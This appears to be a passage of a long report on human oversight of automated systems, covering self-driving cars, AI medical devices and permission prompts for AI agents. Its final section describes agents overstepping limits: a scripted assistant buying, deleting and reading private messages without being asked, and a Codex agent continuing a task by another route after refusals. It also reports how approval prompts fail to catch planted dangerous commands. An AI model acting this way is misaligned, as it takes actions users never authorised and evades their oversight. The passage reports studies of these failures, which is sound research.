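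If the person watching relaxes as the software improves, much of the benefit can be lost. Suppose software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the watcher catches 90 per cent of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If engineers make these mistakes ten times rarer, but the watcher relaxes and catches only half of them, one gets through every 20,000 miles, which is only a twofold improvement.

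Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. One of these is taking over when the machine fails. That usually takes more skill than routine operation, yet the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge also drew on Mackworth's work to argue that people cannot keep up an effective watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice if the alarm stops working. The trouble in Tempe was the inadequate alarm rather than lost skill, since the NTSB ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system.

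A person who examines every output can also fail by trusting the machine over her own judgement, which is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

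Checking everything is also unpleasant work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people with relevant expertise oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. These were design workshops, not a controlled experiment, so they show what overseers preferred but not whether the preferred methods caught more errors.

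When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had improved human monitoring and made its cars much less dependent on it. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited its cars to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

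### One question from hundreds of cars

If the software can detect when it needs help, nobody has to watch an uneventful road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, runs cars with no one at the wheel, and remote staff answer the software's queries. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

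Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to congestion on already overloaded streets. When the city asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

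Waymo's account has no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but an invented example shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can clear 40 a minute between them. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive per minute, which keeps five reviewers busy on average. If requests arrive independently, standard queueing formulas imply that only about one in three million will find all 20 reviewers busy, so a manager might well cut staff.

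Then the lights fail, and demand rises to 100 requests a minute. The queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait 15 minutes, because the reviewers need that long to clear 600 requests. By then the traffic in front of the car will have changed, and the reviewer must judge a new scene. Even if demand drops straight back to 10 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 30 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to disappear. To keep up with the surge, the company would need 50 reviewers, and on a normal day about 45 of them would have nothing to do.

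The manager wrongly assumed that the requests were independent. A power cut creates the same problem at every junction at once, so the requests arrive together when conditions are worst. Waiting cars can also create more requests, because they block the lane and the cars stuck behind them may then need help too. If every ten waiting cars generate one more request per minute, the queue after ten minutes is about 1,030 instead of 600. A real queue would eventually stop growing because the fleet is finite, but by then most of the cars would be stationary.

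Photographs from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car as independent, including when it assists them remotely. A reviewer may answer every question correctly and still release the cars in the wrong order.

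Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and saw the danger in cars losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its explanation. The two problems need different remedies, because extra reviewers can shorten a backlog but can't help a car that has no signal.

Waymo said that the confirmation rule dated from its early, cautious deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. It said it would now send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews, but it did not announce that it would hire more reviewers. The software update replaces hundreds of separate answers with information sent to the whole fleet. In Conant and Ashby's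 terms, the cars now respond to the cause of the disturbance. This works for causes that the company has identified, but a flood or an earthquake could produce a different question in every car.

Fewer confirmations may also mean more mistakes, depending on how often reviewers used to disagree with the car. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure. If reviewers nearly always agreed, the step added delay and very little safety.

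Human drivers had no one to ask, so at dark junctions they watched each other and took turns, which is a simple form of continuous interaction. Its capacity grows with the size of the emergency, because every junction has its own drivers. At some junctions this was not enough, and police officers had to direct traffic. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot tell from these facts how much its cars contributed.

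### What EU law asks of an overseer

As currently written, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, border and asylum work.

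The Tempe operator had many of the abilities listed in Article 14. Uber had taught her the system's limitations, and she could have overridden it at any moment by touching the brake. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and hers was not. But the abilities it lists would not have kept her eyes on the road. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak remedy, because people who know about a bias can still have it.

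The San Francisco case shows a different gap in Article 14, which sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee or how long a system may wait for an answer. Its "safe state" is also hard to define for a fleet, because several hundred cars stopping at once can block a city, even though a single car that stops and turns on its hazard lights is usually fairly safe.

The rule does not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The EU had planned to apply it to the Annex III uses from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

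Even then, Article 14 will not directly bind driverless cars. The Act exempts products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of its provisions, and that section includes the EU's vehicle-approval laws (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2* and *Annex I*). The EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws.

### Making the company answerable

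A government can also hold a company responsible for harm and let it decide how to prevent it. Uber settled with members of the victim's family soon after the Tempe crash, and prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have put her phone away, but only Uber could have kept the emergency braking on, restored the second employee or checked the recordings, and her punishment did nothing to encourage those precautions.

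The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places more responsibility on companies. It defines a car as travelling "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that relies on a watchful driver therefore cannot qualify. The government must authorise a car before it may drive itself, applying principles designed to ensure that such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a "self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping it up to standard.

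SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, explains that while a car drives itself, anyone in the driver's seat can avoid liability for offences that arise from how it drives, and the self-driving entity is primarily responsible. This immunity has exceptions, and it would not have protected the Tempe operator, because Uber's car depended on her to watch it. A company that tests a car with a safety driver can therefore still leave much of the legal risk with an employee.

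The UK Parliament also set out how an authorised car may hand control back to a person. The car must issue a demand that the person can perceive, allow enough time to respond, and keep driving safely in the meantime. If the person does not respond, the car must deal with that safely too. Uber's software warned the operator early when the car was about to leave its mapped area, and slowed the car gradually if she did not respond. But in the emergency at Tempe, its alarm came far too late for her to take over safely. For cars with no one in charge on board, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey, presumably including a backlog of unanswered requests.

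The government can issue fines, order problems to be put right, and suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). It can also prosecute companies that mislead it about safety. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame, so that fear of punishment does not discourage people from explaining what went wrong. Under an Act of 2018, an injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In *Liability to Licensing*, Simmons & Simmons expects that Act to remain the basis of civil liability. The Act gives insurers a reason to charge more for a dangerous car without waiting for the government to act.

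Nobody yet knows how well these incentives work, because only parts of the Act are in force. Those parts include the permits for automated passenger services, which began on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

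The best evidence on robotaxi safety comes from the United States and is favourable. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found about 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. Waymo employees took part in both studies, and neither covers enough miles to settle the question of deaths, since American drivers cause little more than one death per 100 million miles. But the differences are large and appear in both crash records and insurance claims.

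These cars achieved that record without anyone continuously watching the road for them. The figures cannot show how much the remote reviewers contributed, and they leave out most of what went wrong in San Francisco. A car that blocks a junction for 15 minutes usually causes no crash or insurance claim, even if an ambulance is stuck behind it. Unless a city records such delays and charges the company for them, liability gives it little reason to prepare for all its cars requesting help at once.

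## Medical AI: approval of a product that keeps changing

Britain is only beginning to authorise self-driving cars, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first medical device containing AI in 1995. For software that detects disease, the aim is to limit how many sick people it misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. FDA reviewers judge both from the maker's application before the product goes on sale. They cannot see the patients, equipment and working habits at each hospital that will later use it.

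### Clearance by comparison

The FDA classes most AI devices as moderate risk, and these usually reach the market through a route called 510(k). As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to one already legally on sale. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can instead use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires clinical evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices in July 2025, of which 1,195 (96 per cent) had come through 510(k).

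By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The products include MRI scanners, software that looks for tooth decay, and an Apple feature that warns of possible high blood pressure. The true total is higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms, as it explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

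Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that a 510(k) clearance does not require a prospective test, in which researchers enrol patients and follow what happens to them. A maker can run its software on stored scans for which the diagnosis is known. That shows whether the software finds what experts found, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated for outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions to hospital.

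These figures understate the evidence somewhat, since the FDA's public summaries leave out most of what makers submit. It also wouldn't make sense to require a trial measuring deaths for software that sharpens MRI images. The lack of trial evidence matters more when doctors use software to identify which patients need treatment.

Clearance by comparison can also let small losses in performance accumulate. If reviewers accepted each new device as equivalent even though it was two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall ten points over five generations without anyone approving a large drop.

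### How a correct approval goes out of date

Suppose software flags 90 per cent of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity). Its maker tests it in a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the software flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 90 of the 900 who do not, so half of the patients it flags have the disease.

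A hospital then runs the same software on all its wards, where only 2 per cent of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who are well, so now only 18 of 116 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds that an alarm is right = odds that a patient is ill × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

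The last fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the clinic the odds of illness are 1 to 9, so the odds that an alarm is right are even. On the wards the odds of illness are 1 to 49, so the odds that an alarm is right are 9 to 49. To make half the alarms right again without losing sensitivity, the maker would have to raise the specificity to about 98.2 per cent.

The software has not changed, and a reviewer who remeasured its sensitivity and specificity could find both still at 90 per cent. But staff who learn that five alarms in six are false may stop hurrying to respond. If they act on a random half of the alarms, they will help about 9 of the 20 sick patients instead of 18.

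A hospital could easily miss this if it monitored only the total number of alarms, which has fallen from 180 to 116 per 1,000 patients and looks like an improvement. Checking a sample of 50 alarms would quickly reveal the problem, because about 8 would be correct instead of 25. Missed patients are much harder to find. Two of the 884 patients the software did not flag are ill, so staff would have to examine about 440 of them for every missed case they found.

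Sensitivity and specificity can change too, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or its laboratory changes a test. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline in either can go unnoticed for months.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without FDA clearance, so its history is evidence about how software performs after release, but not about the quality of FDA reviews.

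In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Random guessing would do this half the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but at Michigan the figure was 63 per cent. At the alarm level they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

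*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 47 per cent on the same measure, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 per cent. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on records of its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site. To compare the sites, they set the alarm at each to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

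| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that sets off the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the fewest false alarms among patients without sepsis, but a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon because, as in the previous example, sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Sepsis was slightly more common in Michigan than at Emory, so rarity does not explain why an alarm in Michigan was only about half as likely to be right. The model was worse at telling which of Michigan's patients had sepsis, perhaps because a large referral hospital treats more complicated cases.

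No single alarm level would have suited all four systems. If Michigan had used Emory's level of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. A national authority can check that a product has a sound method for setting the level, but somebody in each hospital has to set it.

The second version still needs a lot of staff time. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for every case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

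Even the measurement of success is uncertain. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help the alarm count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. But all four had already used the first version, so there was no comparison with patients whom no model had scored.

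By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A correction had existed for almost three years, but each organisation had to decide whether to install it.

### What recalls reveal

The usual correction for a fault found after a device's release is a recall, which may be a withdrawal or only a repair, such as a software update. Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

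About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Lee and colleagues also compared devices according to whether their FDA summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. But big manufacturers also tend to have more units in use, so more people have a chance to discover a fault.

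The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. However, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found that, among 903 devices, those without clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, and the median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years. Only 13 of the 43 had a published clinical performance study, compared with about half of AI devices overall. The three studies draw on much the same products and databases, so they do not independently confirm one another.

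The link does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways. Recall figures also include only faults that somebody has noticed and attributed to the device. The software in the earlier example, where five in six alarms are false, would probably never be recalled, because it still performs exactly as its maker promised.

### Permission for changes that have not happened yet

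A maker can often restore accuracy by retraining its software on newer data. But the FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after review. If retraining changes the device significantly, the maker generally has to make a new submission and wait for another approval before releasing the correction.

The FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it plans to make when it first applies, and the FDA approves them along with the device. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* describes the plan's three parts. The description of modifications states what the maker may change. The modification protocol specifies how the maker will develop and test each change, and what result counts as a pass. The impact assessment weighs the benefits of the changes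 against their risks.

For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, the description might permit retraining for a new model of scanner. The protocol might then require a test on 500 previously unused scans, with a sensitivity of at least 90 per cent and no decline for any age group. The impact assessment might cover the risk that training on the new scanner makes the software worse on old ones, and how the test would detect this.

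The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker had to check that the new version performed no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

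The FDA thus approves a rule for making corrections, and the maker applies it without asking again. This removes a delay from the feedback loop while keeping the test, but it works only for changes somebody foresaw. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised the FDA's final guidance, note that the maker must carry out the changes exactly as authorised and that some modifications will still need a new submission. The plan also helps little if nobody notices that the software has become less accurate.

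Few makers have adopted the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 per cent). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent). But its total seems low, because the FDA Law Blog counted 253 AI devices authorised that year. Using that total, the share would be 11 per cent.

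Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds makers back. Some may have no plans to change their software, and others may find it hard to specify, before their first sale, what they will want to change and how they will test those changes.

### Who watches after release

Manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, but these reports do little to expose a gradual loss of accuracy. If the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, the doctor has nothing to report, at least until the patient falls ill.

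The US government is still working out what to do about this. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee these devices after release. In August 2026 the FDA also sought views on monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

The most concrete step came in November, when the FDA gave ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical safety, a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them. But it is still looking for hospitals to help build the evaluation framework, and its president, Marcus Schabacker,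 gave no timetable.

Measuring across many hospitals makes it easier to tell a real decline from chance. Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis cases a month and its software normally catches 60 per cent of them, or 12. If the software deteriorates and catches only 45 per cent, it will catch about 9, which could easily be bad luck. Across fifty such hospitals, it would catch about 450 cases out of 1,000 instead of 600, far too large a drop to be chance. But if the software deteriorated at only one of the fifty, the combined figure would hardly move, so somebody at that hospital would have to notice the problem.

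That person also needs the authority to act. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle, before they introduce a tool, who can override it immediately, suspend it across a unit, and later decide that it is safe to switch on again. He also doubts the value of merely requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray the software has interpreted. This requirement does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors, and people who check a mostly reliable machine tend to relax, as in the driverless cars, so the hospital has to test the reviewers as well as the software.

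### Paying for results

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally paid for separate services, such as an appointment, which gives companies little reason to develop software that keeps patients well between appointments. In December 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, introduced a voluntary ten-year scheme called ACCESS to test regular payments for managing a patient's chronic illness. The total paid depends on whether patients' health improves.

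ACCESS began on 5 July 2026, and TechTarget reports that the agency selected more than 150 organisations to take part. They treat conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. Targets depend on each patient's starting point, so one might be to lower blood pressure by 10 points. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, an organisation receives full payment only if at least half of its patients meet all their required targets in 2026–27. Companies disagree about whether the payment rates are adequate.

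The FDA has linked a pilot called TEMPO to the scheme. The agency plans to select up to about ten device makers in each of four clinical areas. It does not intend to enforce certain rules for these makers, including the need for authorisation before sale, as long as their devices are for use in ACCESS care. In return, the makers must collect and report data on how patients fare.

The FDA selected the glucose-sensor company Dexcom as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot on 22 July 2026, according to the agency's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026). Dexcom's programme gives patients and their doctors glucose data and AI-generated insights, and is meant to help screen for diabetes and improve blood sugar control. The FDA states that it has not yet evaluated whether the programme is effective for these uses. When the FDA announced the pilot, it did not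 specify how much evidence a maker would need to join, according to *Staying on TEMPO*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

Payment for results has an advantage over a single review before sale. If an ACCESS company's software becomes less useful because the company's patients have changed, fewer of them will reach their targets and the company may lose money. Medicare does not have to find out why. The company has a reason to look for the cause and can try any remedy that the remaining rules allow.

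But a company may also earn the payment without helping anyone. Blood pressure fluctuates, and a patient who joins on a bad day, at 155, may measure 143 at the next visit with no treatment. That would count as a fall of 12 points unless the scheme corrects for it, for example by averaging several readings at the start. The rule about half the patients also gives the company no reason to help the rest once 60 per cent have reached their targets. A patient with three targets, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has only about a 51 per cent chance of meeting all three, so companies may prefer patients with fewer problems.

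Results-based payment also responds poorly to rare harm. If software gives dangerous advice to one patient in 5,000, a company with 1,000 patients will probably see no case in its first year, and one case would barely affect its average results. The FDA appears to have considered this, since it weighs the risk to patients when it selects devices for TEMPO. ACCESS has run for only a few months, so nobody can yet say whether it improves health or saves money.

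### What approval can do that a later penalty cannot

A company that needs approval must produce evidence before it can earn anything from its product. Once the product is selling, the incentive reverses, because a careful trial costs money and might show that the product does not work. Lunde lists poorly aligned financial incentives among the reasons so few companies run rigorous trials. A fine or a lower payment can discourage a company from selling a bad device, but only if someone detects the harm and traces it to the software, and the company can still pay. Neither can undo the harm to a patient whose cancer went undetected for a year.

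This argument supports a demanding approval process better than it supports 510(k), which clears many products without prospective evidence. But a demanding process can also do harm by delaying useful devices. If a device would save 100 lives a year, a trial that delays it by a year leads to about 100 deaths that recall databases don't record.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would let patients benefit early and give the maker a strong reason to finish the study. It would also suit a product whose performance can change, because the FDA could ask for data from current patients. But the threat is credible only if the FDA would let a clearance lapse when hundreds of hospitals depend on the software. Ren and Caiani suggest introducing devices with weak evidence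 under controlled conditions and closer monitoring. If that meant starting with a few hospitals, the FDA would find it easier to let a clearance lapse.

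## AI agents: permission for each action

AI agents edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf. The user may have to decide every few seconds whether an agent can take its next step, whereas a hospital decides only once whether to install a piece of software. Stability here means that the agent leaves everything outside the task alone, including other files, the bank balance and private messages, unless the user wants them changed or opened.

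*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked users for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit where the agent could act, and 14 accepted written rules.

### How an agent asks

The language model inside an agent cannot touch files directly. It writes a request, such as a command to delete a folder, and an ordinary program called a harness carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a session can run to hundreds of these rounds. The harness can pause before carrying out any request and prompt the user to allow or refuse it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally did this by default before every file change and command,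 according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

The user's answer can cover more than one request. Allowing an action once covers only that request, while allowing it for the session covers similar requests until the user closes the agent. "Always allow" remains in force after that. Written rules can cover a type of action in advance. For example, the agent may read anything in the project folder, must ask before deleting, and may never open the folder that holds passwords. Users can also turn off all prompts, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

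It is hard to tell what a standing permission covers. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt displayed a long compound command, with an option to stop asking about "sed -i", which edits files in place. Choosing that option would have let the agent edit any file in this way without asking. Bans on particular commands can be too narrow, because an agent that may not use the ordinary delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. Wang and colleagues add that permissions tend only to grow, because each "always allow" widens them and none of the products had a systematic way to narrow them again.

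The scope of a refusal can be just as unclear. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but continued the task another way, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

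### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, all Americans who did not work in the software industry, each supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and announcing the trip in public.

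One group decided whether to allow each of the 18 actions. For another group, an AI model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight run automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and opening private information). For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

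| | Asked about everything | Automatic sorting | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Yan estimates that they stopped 20 percentage points less than people who were asked about everything (plausible range 8 to 32). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the group with automatic sorting, but that difference could be chance once Yan allows for the number of comparisons. Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after Yan stopped assigning people to groups at random. Among the 94 participants whom Yan assigned at random, the gap between writing rules and being asked about everything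 was larger, at 25 points.

Protection left a small amount of necessary work unfinished. People who were asked about every action completed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones, refusing on average about two necessary actions for every three people. People with automatic sorting completed 96.9 per cent. Among the randomly assigned participants, rule-writers completed about 4 percentage points more of the necessary work than people who were asked about every action, though there were only 16 rule-writers.

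Even the best-protected group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching requests it saw, or 40.3 per cent. At that rate, a user who decided independently on five such requests would have about a 92 per cent chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.597⁵). To bring that chance below 10 per cent, the user would have to approve no more than about 2 per cent of such requests.

The 92 per cent is a rough guide, because both the requests and the people differed. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, a request that looks harmless. Without it, the approval rate is 32 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five requests is approved is 86 per cent. Decisions by the same person are also unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case where 40 per cent of people approve everything and the rest refuse everything, the chance of at least one approval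 stays at 40 per cent however many requests there are. Real users fall somewhere in between, but 33 of the 35 rule-writers approved at least one overreaching action.

The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. This is understandable for spending, since a ban would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. But none of the day's tasks required private information, so a ban in that category would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking any of those tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that ban, though they could not know in advance what the assistant would request.

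Yan's data cannot show why the rule-writers approved so many of the requests that came back to them. Their rules had already settled some requests before they saw them, so the approval rates in the table are not strictly comparable. However, this filtering cannot explain the gap, because 60 per cent of all overreaching actions in this group went ahead, including those the rules settled. Writing rules may have made people feel safe enough to relax, but they did not report feeling more in control than the other groups.

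### Fatigue, unclear prompts and reasonable trust

Programmers approve far more often than Yan's participants did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. An approval rate alone cannot show that the cause is approval fatigue, the usual explanation, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of requests.

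A better test is to plant a harmful request and see how many people refuse it. A research firm ran this test for Anthropic with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on programming tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

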